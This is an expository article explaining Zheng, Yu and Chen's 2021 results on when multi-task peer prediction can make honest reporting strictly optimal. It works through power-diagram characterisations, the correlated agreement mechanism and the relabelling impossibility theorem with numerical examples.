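# The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction: the results of Zheng, Yu and Chen

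## Paying for honest reports when no answer can be checked

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for collecting honest information when nobody can check the answers. The designer of the scheme asks several people about the same thing and pays each of them according to how their answer compares with the others' answers. Researchers have proposed such schemes for product reviews, surveys, image labelling and forecasts of distant events. Most of the literature presents particular payment rules. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) asks more generally whether any rule exists under which honesty pays best, given what the designer wants to learn and what she already knows. It deals with the case where each person answers several similar questions. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 22nd ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in July 2021,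 when Zheng, Yu and Chen were all at Harvard.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Peer grading is an everyday example. An online course with a hundred thousand students cannot employ enough teachers to mark the essays, so each student marks a few of the others'. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) had this kind of work in mind in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. The teacher cannot check every grade without marking every essay, and Dasgupta and Ghosh think that doing enough random spot checks to create the right incentives would be too wasteful. The teacher can instead compare the grades that two students gave the same essay.

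If the teacher pays both students whenever their grades match, they can collect the full payment by writing "pass" on every essay without reading any. Careful readers earn less because they sometimes disagree. When both students pass a single essay, the teacher can't tell from those grades whether they read it and liked it or didn't read it at all.

The rule also gives a student who does read the essay a reason to lie. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives a numerical example for product ratings that also applies to essays. Suppose that half the essays are good, and that a reader likes a good essay with probability 0.85 and a weak one with probability 0.45. A student who dislikes an essay then lowers their estimate of the chance that the other reader liked it from 65% to 54%, which is still more than half. If the other student is honest and students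 are paid only for matching, the better answer is "pass".

### What a second task adds

Miller and his co-authors still compared one student's report with another's, but they no longer paid for a match. The student reports only an impression, and the designer turns it into a forecast of the other student's grade. A good impression implies a 71% chance of "pass", and a bad one implies 54%. The designer then pays for the accuracy of that forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating the true probability. One such formula pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other student wrote. A student with a bad impression expects about −0.69 from reporting it and about −0.75 from writing "pass". (The designer can add a constant to make the payments positive.) As long as the other student is honest, a student expects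 to earn less by lying than by reporting honestly.

The weakness is that the designer needs to know the numbers. Suppose that in a second course nine essays in ten are good and everything else is the same.

| Probability that the other student writes "pass" | Half the essays are good | Nine in ten are good |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the essay | 65% | 81% |
| After a bad impression | 54% | 73% |
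| After a good impression | 71% | 83% |

If the designer uses the payments from the first course in the second, a student with a bad impression expects −0.66 from honesty and −0.58 from writing "pass", so the student does better by lying. No other payment rule can make honesty best in both courses if the designer does not know which course she is dealing with and looks at only one essay and two grades. Whatever the payments are, the expected gain from writing "pass" instead of "fail" is a linear function of the probability that the other student writes "pass". That gain would have to be negative at 54%, positive at 71%, negative at 73% and positive at 83%, but a linear function changes sign at most once.

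A second essay solves this problem, because the other student's grade on it is evidence of how often that student writes "pass" in general, which is the first row of the table. In both courses, a bad impression lowers the probability of "pass" below this general rate and a good impression raises it above. The designer can therefore reward agreement beyond what the general rate would produce, without knowing which course it is. One grade is a very noisy estimate of the rate, but the payment only has to be right on average if students care about their expected earnings.

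The same comparison exposes the lazy pair. In the first course, two honest readers' grades match 62.5% of the time on a shared essay and 54.5% of the time on two different essays. Two students who always write "pass" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they agree no more often on a shared essay than on different ones.

The 2005 paper by Miller and his co-authors in *Management Science* assumed a designer who knows the whole probability distribution. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removed the need for that knowledge by asking people to predict others' answers as well as give their own, but its guarantee requires a very large number of respondents. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh, and independently Witkowski and Parkes, studied settings with several yes-or-no tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh reward two graders for agreeing on a task, minus the agreement expected from their reports on other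 tasks. Their method needs only a few reports per task.

### The model of Zheng, Yu and Chen

Each task has a hidden state $\omega$, such as the true quality of an essay. There are $n$ participants, and participant $i$ privately observes a signal $s_i$ about the state. The joint distribution $\mu(\omega, s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ is called the information structure. In the essay example, it determines how common good essays are, how reliable each reader is, and how correlated the readers' impressions are. There are $T > 1$ tasks, each drawn independently from $\mu$. Someone who already knew $\mu$ would learn nothing about one essay from the grades on another, but the designer doesn't know $\mu$ and can use those grades to learn about it.

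The designer knows only that the true $\mu$ lies in a set $M$. If $M$ has a single member, she knows $\mu$ exactly, as Miller and his co-authors assumed. In the example above, $M$ has two members, one for each course. Other papers work with larger sets, such as all information structures in which certain pairs of signals are positively correlated, or all those in which the signals are independent once the state is fixed.

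The designer also decides what to ask. An honest participant reports $r_i = f_{i,\mu}(s_i)$, a number or a list of numbers computed from the signal. The report depends only on the signal if the designer asks for the signal itself, but it also depends on $\mu$ if she asks for the probability that the essay is good. After a bad impression, that probability is 21% in the first course and 71% in the second, so honest students in different courses would report different numbers even if they had the same signal.

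A payment rule $p_i$ may depend on everybody's reports on all $T$ tasks. Zheng and colleagues call a rule strictly truthful for $\mu$ if, when the others are honest, honesty earns strictly more in expectation than anything else:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[p_i(R_i^{(1:T)}, R_{-i}^{(1:T)})\big] > \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[p_i(\sigma_i(S_i^{(1:T)}), R_{-i}^{(1:T)})\big]$$

Here $R_i^{(1:T)}$ stands for participant $i$'s honest reports on tasks 1 to $T$, $R_{-i}^{(1:T)}$ for everyone else's honest reports, $S_i^{(1:T)}$ for participant $i$'s signals, and $\sigma_i$ for any strategy that departs from honesty after at least one signal. Game theorists call this a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

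A problem is elicitable if a single payment rule is strictly truthful for every $\mu$ in $M$. Each of the two courses in the table is easy on its own, since the designer can tailor the payments to it. But if $M$ contains both courses and there is only one essay, no single rule is strictly truthful for both. A peer prediction problem in this theory is therefore a pair $\langle f, M\rangle$, where $f$ is what the designer asks and $M$ is what she knows, and signals or forecasts are elicitable only relative to a particular $M$. Shrinking $M$ can only help, because a rule that works for all of $M$ also works for any subset.

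Recent work on designers who know nothing about the information structure shows how much depends on $M$. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, note that few multi-task mechanisms have good incentives without assumptions on that structure. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) shows how many tasks are needed without such assumptions. With two participants who each have $k$ possible signals, a truthful rule with non-trivial payments needs at least $2k$ tasks, and $2k$ are enough. "Truthful" here means only that no deviation pays more, which is weaker than the strict inequality above.

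Since a rule that draws on all reports at once can be arbitrarily complicated, hard to compute and opaque to the people it pays, Zheng and colleagues give most of their attention to scoring mechanisms. These pay separately for each of a participant's reports:

$$p_i(\tilde r_i^{(1:T)}, \tilde r_{-i}^{(1:T)}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i^{(t)}(\tilde r_i^{(t)}, \tilde r_{-i}^{(1:T)})$$

The tilde marks what people actually report, honest or not. Each term uses one report by participant $i$ and may use all the other participants' reports on every task. So the payment for a student's grade on the third essay can depend on how often the other students pass essays in general. A bonus for giving at least one "fail" in the batch does not fit the formula, because it depends on several of the student's own grades together.

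The restriction excludes no strictly truthful mechanism that Zheng and colleagues knew of. Kong's well-known Determinant Mutual Information mechanism of 2020 falls outside the class. It splits the tasks into two blocks, computes a determinant from the pairs of reports in each, and multiplies the two determinants. It is not strictly truthful, because consistently swapping the names of the answers can earn as much as honest reporting.

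### Strict, informed and strong truthfulness

Strict truthfulness concerns one person's choice while everybody else is honest, not what happens if everybody does something else together. Under the logarithmic rule of Miller and his co-authors, which is strictly truthful, honest students in the first course earn about −0.63 on average. If all of them write "pass" on everything, each earns the logarithm of 0.71, about −0.34, every time. No student gains by deviating alone, because the best answer against people who always write "pass" is "pass". Always writing "pass" is therefore a second equilibrium, which pays more than honesty and yields no information.

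*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls such equilibria the Achilles heel of the field. It cites a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings for the case of one task, two participants and two possible signals. In that case, every mechanism that asks only for signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff. Using several tasks makes stronger guarantees possible, and the paper defines two.

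A mechanism is informed truthful if no combination of strategies pays more than everyone reporting honestly, and the payment is strictly lower if anyone ignores their signal. Other strategies that use the signal may tie with honesty. A mechanism is strongly truthful if everyone reporting honestly pays strictly more than every other combination of strategies, except that people may earn the same if they all relabel their signals in the same way, for instance by swapping "pass" and "fail".

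When the designer asks for signals, every strongly truthful mechanism is also strictly truthful, so a proof that a problem is not elicitable also rules out strongly truthful mechanisms. It does not rule out informed truthful ones, which may let a participant deviate without lowering their expected pay. Kong's determinant mechanism is informed truthful without any knowledge of $\mu$, provided participants treat every task alike. Zheng and colleagues chose strict truthfulness as the most basic guarantee, so a mechanism that solves a problem in their sense may still have a lazy equilibrium with higher pay than truthful reporting.

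### What the participants know and do

The participants in the model know more than the designer. All of them know $\mu$, and each updates on their own signal by Bayes' rule. In practice, they need to be able to calculate probabilities only if the designer asks for forecasts. If the designer asks for signals, a student who trusts the payment rule can just report an impression.

The agents also care only about maximising their expected payment. Shnayder and colleagues note that this excludes, for example, a diner who gives a restaurant a false rating to send it more business. Agents in Zheng and colleagues' model receive their signals without effort, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh let workers choose whether to examine the task properly.

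Another assumption is that each report depends only on the signal for that task. This is questionable when a student receives all the essays at once, since the student may, for example, avoid failing everybody. In a scoring mechanism, the payment for the first essay may also depend on the other student's grade for the second, and a student who has read the second essay can partly predict that grade.

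Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, showed that without this assumption, honesty in Kong's mechanism remains a best response to honest peers, but informed truthfulness fails. In his example, two participants see the same signal as each other on each of four tasks, high or low with equal chance. If both are honest, they earn 1/4 on average. If both ignore their signals and report high, low, high, low, they earn 1 every time.

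Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, replace the fully Bayesian participant with one who learns from past payments. Two participants answer a long sequence of yes-or-no tasks, choosing each time among four strategies: tell the truth, flip the answer, always say 1, or always say 0. A common minimum requirement on a learning method is "no regret", meaning that any shortfall in average payment relative to the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero in the long run. Feng, Yu and Chen prove that, for any mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, there are no-regret methods with which the two never settle on telling the truth, because they can follow a prearranged sequence of answers unrelated to their signals.

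Their positive result covers methods that choose among the four strategies by accumulated payments and favour whichever is ahead. It assumes positively correlated signals and the correlated agreement mechanism, which for two answers rewards a match on the same task and penalises a match across different tasks. Under these assumptions, the two participants end up either both telling the truth or both flipping their answers. The version presented at NeurIPS in 2022 stated this for the whole family of methods. After Sergey Alexeev found a problem with that claim, a revision of November 2026 added the condition that, as one strategy pulls ahead, the chance of choosing any other must shrink fast enough. Without this condition, the proof still shows that the probability of the common strategy tends to one, but the participants can keep straying from it forever if the probability of straying shrinks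 too slowly.

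## Which problems can be solved when each task is paid separately

A geometric test shows whether a problem is elicitable with a single task. Frongillo and Witkowski (2017) proved the test correct for mechanisms that ask only for signals, in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*. Zheng and colleagues restate it for reports of any kind and extend it to several tasks.

### One task: sorting posteriors into cells

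Suppose there are three possible signals, a, b and c, and a participant earns 1 for matching the peer and 0 otherwise. After seeing a signal, the participant has a posterior about the peer's signal, which consists of three probabilities that sum to one. All such triples form a triangle. The best report is the signal the peer most probably saw, so the triangle divides into three regions, one for each report. Honesty is strictly best only if each signal leads to a posterior in the region for reporting that signal. In an example from Frongillo and Witkowski, a participant who has seen c gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.2, 0.55 and 0.25, and so does better by reporting b. If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.25 and 0.55, the participant would report c.

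Any other table of payments also divides the triangle into regions, which form a power diagram. A power diagram has a point $v_y$ and a weight $w_y$ for each report $y$. A location $q$ belongs to the cell of the point with the smallest power distance, $\|q - v_y\|^2 - w_y$. If all weights are equal, this is the nearest point. Raising a point's weight enlarges its cell. The cells are convex, and the boundary between two of them is straight and perpendicular to the line through their points.

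To see why payments produce such a diagram, let $v_y$ be the list of payments for report $y$, one for each possible report by the peer, and set $w_y = \|v_y\|^2$. Then

$$\|q - v_y\|^2 - w_y = \|q\|^2 - 2\langle q, v_y\rangle$$

A participant with posterior $q$ expects to earn $\langle q, v_y\rangle$ by reporting $y$. Since $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every report, the report with the smallest power distance has the highest expected payment. Conversely, the designer can turn any power diagram into payments by paying $v_y(x) - \tfrac12\|v_y\|^2 + \tfrac12 w_y$ for report $y$ when the peer reports $x$.

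A single-task problem is therefore elicitable exactly when, for each participant, some power diagram puts the posteriors for different honest reports into different cells. The same diagram must work for every information structure in $M$. When the peer can only write "pass" or "fail", a posterior is a single number and the cells are intervals. In the two courses discussed earlier, the posteriors are 54% and 73% for "fail" and 71% and 83% for "pass", so no cut-off separates the two reports.

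With three signals, convex regions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose one straight line separates region a from both b and c, and the boundary between b and c meets that line like the stem of a T. The points for b and c would both have to lie on the perpendicular to that line through the point for a, so all three points would lie on one line. The boundary between b and c would then be parallel to the first boundary and could not meet it.

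### Two worlds that one task cannot separate

Two participants each see a high signal (H) or a low one (L). The designer knows only that one of two worlds is true.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Both see H | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| First sees H, second sees L | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| First sees L, second sees H | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Both see L | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Peer sees H, overall | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Peer sees H, given own signal H | 0.80 | 0.60 |
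| Peer sees H, given own signal L | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A participant who sees L in world A and one who sees H in world B both believe the peer saw H with probability 0.6. With one task, they expect the same earnings from any given report, so no payment rule can make the first strictly prefer to report L and the second strictly prefer to report H. But the marginal probability of H differs between the worlds. It is above 0.6 in world A and below 0.6 in world B.

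With a second task, the designer can pay 1 if a report matches the peer's report on the same task, and subtract 1 if it matches the peer's report on the other task. Honest reporting then has a strictly higher expected payment in both worlds, whichever signal the participant sees. In world A, a participant who sees L expects 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 from reporting L and 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 from reporting H, while one who sees H expects 0.05 from reporting H and −0.05 from reporting L. In world B, a participant expects 0.1 from reporting the signal they saw and −0.1 from reporting the other one.

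This is a two-task version of the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh. In the original, the designer calculates the deduction from the participant's reports on some of their other tasks and the peer's reports on some of theirs, with no task in both sets. If the participant reported H on a fraction $a$ of the first set and the peer reported H on a fraction $b$ of the second, the deduction is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. When each set contains only one task, the deduction is 1 if the participant's report on a second task matches the peer's report on a third, and 0 otherwise.

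The rule is a scoring mechanism, even though the deduction for one task depends on the participant's reports on other tasks. The deduction is linear in each of those reports, so the designer can regroup the total payment into terms that each contain only one of the participant's own reports, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do in their proof.

### The exact condition for several tasks

In the two-world example, the cut-off between L and H is the marginal, which is 0.75 in one world and 0.5 in the other. Zheng and colleagues worked out exactly how a scoring mechanism can make the cells move with the marginal. Their main result, Theorem 4.4, covers problems with finitely many possible reports.

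Let $u$ be the marginal distribution of the others' reports on one task. A problem is elicitable by a scoring mechanism if and only if two things hold for each participant:

1. For every marginal $u$ that $M$ allows, a power diagram puts the posteriors that belong to different honest reports into different cells. Only the information structures with that marginal count.
2. The designer can choose the points and weights of these diagrams so that they are affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant) of the distribution of the others' reports on the remaining $T-1$ tasks.

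In symbols, the second requirement is

$$v_y(u) = D_y\, u^{\otimes(T-1)} + e_y, \qquad w_y(u) = h_y^{\top} u^{\otimes(T-1)}$$

where $D_y$ is a matrix and $e_y$ and $h_y$ are vectors that do not depend on $u$. The expression $u^{\otimes(T-1)}$ lists the probabilities of all combinations of reports on $T-1$ tasks. Because the tasks are independent, each of these probabilities is a product of $T-1$ entries of $u$. The points and weights must therefore be polynomials in $u$ of degree at most $T-1$: linear with two tasks, at most quadratic with three. The power distance here is $\langle q, v_y\rangle - w_y$, which gives the same family of diagrams as the squared distance once the points are reflected and rescaled and the weights adjusted.

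To prove that the condition is necessary, start from a strictly truthful scoring mechanism. Let $p(y,x,z)$ be the payment for report $y$ on one task when the others report $x$ on that task and $z$ on the remaining ones. No other payment depends on $y$, so the participant simply chooses the $y$ with the highest expected $p$. The signal on this task changes the participant's belief about $x$ but not about $z$. Averaging over $z$ first gives

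$$\alpha_y(x) = \sum_z \Pr\nolimits_u(z)\, p(y,x,z)$$

and a participant with posterior $q$ expects $\langle q, \alpha_y\rangle$ from reporting $y$. Strict truthfulness means that the honest report has the highest value, without ties. If we set $v_y = -\alpha_y$ and $w_y = 0$, the highest payment becomes the smallest power distance, so each posterior lies in the cell of its honest report. The points are also linear in the probabilities of $z$, as the theorem requires. (Zheng and colleagues drop the minus sign near the end of their proof, which is harmless because the sign can go into $D_y$.)

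For the other direction, suppose that suitable diagrams exist. The designer reads the payment off their coefficients:

$$p(y,x,z) = -D_y[x,z] - e_y[x] + h_y[z]$$

Averaged over $z$ and $x$, this equals $-\langle q, v_y(u)\rangle + w_y(u)$, the negative of the power distance. The participant's posterior lies in the cell of the honest report, so the honest report earns strictly more than any other.

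The designer does not need to know $u$ for this, because she uses the others' actual reports on the remaining tasks instead. As with the second essay, the payment only has to be right on average. This requirement also limits the degree, because $T-1$ independent reports can give an unbiased estimate only of a product of at most $T-1$ probabilities. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* derives its minimum number of tasks from the similar fact that expected payments are polynomials of bounded degree.

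The matching rule from the two-world example is a simple case. Its $D_y$ is zero, and its $e_y$ and $h_y$ both have a −1 in the position of $y$ and zeros elsewhere, so the formula gives 1 for a match here minus 1 for a match there. The points of the diagram stay fixed while the weights change with $u$, and the cell of $y$ contains the posteriors $q$ for which $q(y) - u(y)$ is larger than for any other report. With three answers, the boundaries slide across the triangle without changing direction and always meet at the marginal. The rule works whenever signals are categorical, a term Shnayder and colleagues use to mean that each signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. Their correlated agreement mechanism, which covers more general patterns, is another instance of the theorem.

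### How many tasks the designer needs

A problem can have a suitable diagram for every marginal and still not be elicitable with a given number of tasks. The following example is made up and is not in Zheng and colleagues' paper. An honest peer answers yes or no on each task, with an overall yes rate of $u$. The designer wants the participant to say "High" exactly when $q$, the participant's belief that the peer says yes on this task, exceeds $u^2$, and "Low" otherwise. For a range of values of $u$, $M$ contains beliefs arbitrarily close to $u^2$ on both sides.

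For any fixed $u$, the diagram is just a cut at $u^2$. But with two tasks, the expected advantage of "High" over "Low" has the form

$$q\,A(u) + (1-q)\,B(u)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are linear functions of $u$, possibly with a constant. This must be positive just above the cut and negative just below it, so it is zero at $q = u^2$. Hence $u^2 A(u) + (1-u^2)B(u) = 0$ for every $u$ in the range, and therefore for every $u$, because a polynomial that vanishes on a whole interval is zero everywhere. It follows that $B(u)$ is a multiple of $u^2$. A linear function can only be a multiple of $u^2$ if it is zero, and then $A$ is zero too. "High" and "Low" would always earn the same on average, so no scoring mechanism can do it with two tasks.

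Three tasks are enough to solve this problem. A participant who says "High" earns 1 if the peer says yes on this task and loses 1 if the peer says yes on both of the others. "Low" pays nothing. The expected payment for "High" is $q - u^2$, where $q$ is the probability that the peer says yes on this task and $u$ is the probability that the peer says yes on any one of the others. This is positive exactly when the participant should say "High".

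The impossibility depends on beliefs coming arbitrarily close to the cut. Suppose that $u$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and that every belief is more than 0.01 away from $u^2$. The designer can then pay 0.24 for "High", plus 1 if the peer says yes on this task, minus 1 if the peer says yes on one other task. This moves the cut to $u - 0.24$, which is within 0.01 of $u^2$ for every $u$ in that range, so two tasks are enough.

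The theorem's second requirement is also no obstacle if $M$ allows only $K$ different marginals and there are at least $K$ tasks. Polynomials of degree $K-1$ can take any values at $K$ different marginals, so the designer can choose a suitable diagram for each marginal separately. This is why two tasks were enough for the two worlds.

### Simpler ways to rule a problem out

Zheng and colleagues give two tests for showing that a problem has no strictly truthful scoring mechanism. The easier test is Proposition 4.6. If the same posterior can go with two different honest reports at the same marginal, no scoring mechanism is strictly truthful, however many tasks there are. For example, there could be a version of world B in which the participants tend to disagree, so that seeing H gives a belief of 0.4 that the peer saw H, and seeing L gives 0.6. The overall rate of H is still 0.5. If the designer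 can't rule out either version, a participant with a belief of 0.6 should report H in one and L in the other, and the peer's reports on other tasks don't help the designer tell the two versions apart.

A problem fails the test in Proposition 4.5 if a weighted average of posteriors for one report equals a weighted average of posteriors for another at the same marginal. Suppose the overall rate is 0.5 in two possible worlds. In one, H leads to a belief of 0.7 and L to 0.3, and in the other, H leads to 0.4 and L to 0.6. All four beliefs are different, so the problem passes the easier test. But at a fixed marginal, expected payments are linear in the posterior. If H is strictly better than L at both 0.7 and 0.4, it is also strictly better at 0.5. The problem fails because L would also have to be strictly better than H at 0.5, since it must be strictly better at 0.3 and 0.6.

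Passing both tests does not make a problem elicitable. The example with the cut at $u^2$ passes both but can't be solved with two tasks. Unlike Theorem 4.4, though, the tests apply when there are infinitely many possible reports. Zheng and colleagues use Proposition 4.6 for their results on forecasts. Failing either test does not rule out a mechanism that uses several of a participant's reports together.

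### Treating tasks differently

Researchers studying multi-task peer prediction often assume that each participant uses the same strategy on every task, and justify this by having the designer shuffle the tasks. In Theorem 4.1, Zheng and colleagues show that this assumption does not change what scoring mechanisms can elicit. If a scoring mechanism is strictly truthful against consistent strategies, the designer can build another that is strictly truthful even if participants use different strategies on different tasks.

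The new rule averages the original payments over all the ways of reordering the tasks. Suppose a participant is honest on the first task and always says H on the second. Under the averaged rule, they expect the same payment as someone who, under the original rule, tosses a coin on each task to decide between being honest and saying H. The coin-tossing strategy is consistent but not honest, so it earns strictly less than honesty.

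The theorem does not cover the strategies Frongillo studied, in which a report on one task may depend on the signals for all tasks. In world A, a participant who has seen H on both tasks believes the peer will report H with probability 0.8 on each. Under the two-task matching rule, reporting H and reporting L then both earn zero on average, so honesty is no longer strictly best. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this problem by taking the peer's comparison report from a task the participant has not done.

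### Checking the condition

Zheng and colleagues concede that checking whether suitable diagrams exist may not be easy. Part of the job is to recognise whether a given division of space is a power diagram, and Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, do this with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which one looks for numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The user describes each boundary between neighbouring cells $i$ and $j$ by an inequality $a_{ij}^{\top}x \le \gamma_{ij}$ that holds in cell $i$. The program then looks for points $s_i$, numbers $\gamma_i$ and scale factors $\lambda_{ij} \ge 1$ with

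$$\lambda_{ij}\,a_{ij} = s_j - s_i, \qquad \lambda_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij} = \gamma_j - \gamma_i$$

Requiring the scale factors to be at least 1 excludes the useless solution in which all points coincide. It doesn't exclude any actual power diagram, because the designer can always scale one up to meet the requirement. The time needed to find a solution grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and any solution also gives the designer a payment rule.

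For the multi-task theorem, however, this is only a small part of the work. The program handles one marginal at a time and does not check whether the diagrams for different marginals fit together as the theorem requires. For peer prediction, Borgwardt and Frongillo also consider only cells that fill the whole space of posteriors. The posteriors in $M$ often leave gaps, so the designer would first have to decide where in the gaps to draw the boundaries. The cells must also be given as lists of inequalities, and Borgwardt and Frongillo point out that computing these from a list of corners is usually not efficient.

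If $M$ is a finite list of information structures, the designer can solve for the payments directly instead of using the geometry. Each combination of structure, signal and dishonest report gives one linear inequality. She can require honest reporting to beat each dishonest report by at least 1, since she can scale the payments up. The difficulty is the number of payments. With one peer, ten tasks and ratings from one to five stars, there are 1,953,125 combinations of the peer's reports on the other nine tasks. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for designers who use only a summary of those reports. If she uses only how often each rating occurs, there are 715 cases. She loses nothing by this, because the order of independent, identically distributed reports carries no information about $u$.

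The theorem of Zheng and colleagues allows $M$ to be any set. They hope for simpler conditions for larger sets $M$, and ask whether the theorem becomes simpler when $M$ has a particular structure. They also suggest studying other restricted classes of mechanisms. Their results on forecasts do not use the convexity of the cells, and they expect that using it would lead to stronger impossibility results.

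## Relabelled answers and the correlated agreement mechanism of Shnayder and co-authors

Paying for matching answers works with several tasks as long as seeing one signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. This condition fails when possible answers resemble each other. Suppose two people label photographs of animals, and some of the apes look like monkeys. Someone who sees an ape then expects the other person to answer "monkey" more often than usual. Shnayder and colleagues designed the correlated agreement (CA) mechanism for such cases.

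### Which answers count as agreeing

Here is a made-up joint distribution for the photographs:

| First participant sees | Second sees ape | Second sees monkey | Second sees leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Monkey | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Leopard | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Each participant sees an ape with probability 0.33, a monkey with probability 0.33 and a leopard with probability 0.34. If their signals were independent, the first would see an ape and the second a monkey with probability 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.1089. The actual probability is 0.12. The Delta matrix lists this difference for every pair of signals:

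$$\Delta[x,y] = \mu(x,y) - \mu(x)\mu(y), \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0711 & 0.0111 & -0.0822\\ 0.0111 & 0.0711 & -0.0822\\ -0.0822 & -0.0822 & 0.1644\end{pmatrix}$$

A positive entry means that each of the two signals makes the other more likely. Every row and column sums to zero. For simplicity, we assume from here on that no entry is zero.

CA treats two reports as agreeing if their entry is positive. In the version that Zheng and colleagues use, there are two participants and two tasks. A participant who reports $y$ on one task, when the peer reports $x$ on that task and $z$ on the other, receives

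$$p(y,x,z) = \mathrm{Sign}(\Delta[y,x]) - \mathrm{Sign}(\Delta[y,z])$$

where the sign is 1 or −1. The designer has to know the signs but not the sizes of the entries. In the example, "ape" and "monkey" agree with themselves and with each other, while "leopard" agrees only with "leopard". If only the diagonal entries are positive, CA is the matching rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh with the payments doubled.

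The original version scores agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, and uses a third task for the deduction, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) point out in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that two tasks are enough.

Shnayder and colleagues also discuss essay grades from one to five, where one grader's grade makes the same and adjacent grades more likely from another grader. Two graders who earn money only for exact matches can do better by both writing 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Under CA they gain nothing by doing this, because CA already counts a 1 and a 2 as agreeing. A single grader who writes 2 instead of 1 would lose money. The 2 would also agree with a 3 from the peer, but when the grader thinks the essay deserves a 1, the peer is less likely than usual to write 3, so the extra agreement adds more in deductions than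 it earns.

### CA as a power diagram

Zheng and colleagues derive CA from their theorem on scoring mechanisms, which asks for power diagrams whose points and weights are affine in the peer's reports on the other tasks. Let $u$ be the marginal distribution of the peer's reports and $q$ the first participant's posterior about the peer's report after seeing signal $s$. The difference $q - u$ is row $s$ of the Delta matrix divided by the probability of $s$. (The paper leaves out the division, which does not affect the argument because the probability is positive.)

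Let $S_y$ be the row of signs for report $y$. When $y = s$, every sign matches the entry of $q-u$ it multiplies, so $\langle S_y, q-u\rangle$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A row that differs from $S_s$ anywhere gives a smaller value, because at least one entry then counts negatively. So if no two rows are the same, only the honest report gives the highest value.

To turn this into a power diagram, set

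$$v_y = -S_y, \qquad w_y(u) = -\langle S_y, u\rangle$$

The power distance $\langle q, v_y\rangle - w_y(u)$ is then $-\langle S_y, q-u\rangle$, and the posterior lies in the cell of the honest report. Two tasks suffice because the points do not depend on $u$ and the weights are linear in $u$. In the notation of the theorem, $D_y = 0$ and $e_y = h_y = -S_y$. The payment formula $-D_y[x,z] - e_y[x] + h_y[z]$ then gives exactly the CA payment. The same argument, with columns instead of rows, applies to the second participant.

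CA is therefore strictly truthful if the sign matrix has no two identical rows and no two identical columns. The sign matrix for the photographs doesn't meet this condition, because the rows for ape and monkey are both (+, +, −). Someone who has seen an ape expects a payment of about 0.50 from reporting "ape", exactly the same from reporting "monkey", and about −0.50 from reporting "leopard".

### Relabelled copies

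Theorem 4.7 in the paper by Zheng and colleagues shows when no payment rule can separate apes from monkeys. The theorem holds for any number of tasks and is not limited to scoring mechanisms.

Call $\tilde\mu$ a relabelled copy of $\mu$ if it differs only in the names of one participant's reports: for some relabelling $\pi$ that changes at least one name,

$$\tilde\mu(r_i, r_{-i}) = \mu(\pi(r_i), r_{-i})$$

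Relabelling participant $i$'s reports reorders the rows of a joint probability table that has those reports as its rows. By the theorem, if $M$ contains both $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$, no payment rule is strictly truthful for both.

For the proof, let $V_\mu(\sigma)$ be participant $i$'s expected payment under $\mu$ from using strategy $\sigma$ on every task while the others are honest. If the true distribution is $\tilde\mu$ and the participant applies $\pi$ to every honest report, the designer receives reports with the same distribution as honest reports under $\mu$. The payment depends only on the reports, so $V_{\tilde\mu}(\pi) = V_\mu(\text{honest})$. In the same way, undoing the relabelling under $\mu$ produces the reports that honesty would produce under $\tilde\mu$, so $V_\mu(\pi^{-1}) = V_{\tilde\mu}(\text{honest})$. A rule that was strictly truthful for both would give

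$$V_\mu(\text{honest}) > V_\mu(\pi^{-1}) = V_{\tilde\mu}(\text{honest}) > V_{\tilde\mu}(\pi) = V_\mu(\text{honest})$$

which is impossible.

The proof considers only participants who use the same strategy on every task. The result still holds if they can use other strategies too, because honest reporting would then have to outperform more alternatives.

World B from the previous section and its version with disagreeing participants are relabelled copies of each other. The earlier tests ruled out only scoring mechanisms for that pair, but Theorem 4.7 rules out all other mechanisms too. It also shows that no mechanism works for a designer who knows nothing about $\mu$, because the set of all distributions contains every relabelled copy. The absence of relabelled copies is necessary for a set $M$ to be elicitable, but does not guarantee that it is.

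After the proof, Zheng and colleagues ask whether any other reporting strategy could take the place of the relabelling. They answer no, on the grounds that the proof needs an invertible matrix and that permutation matrices are the only invertible Markov matrices (matrices of probabilities whose rows, or columns, each sum to one). The second claim is wrong. A participant who gives the wrong one of two answers a third of the time uses the matrix on the left, which has the inverse on the right:

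$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3\\ 1/3 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

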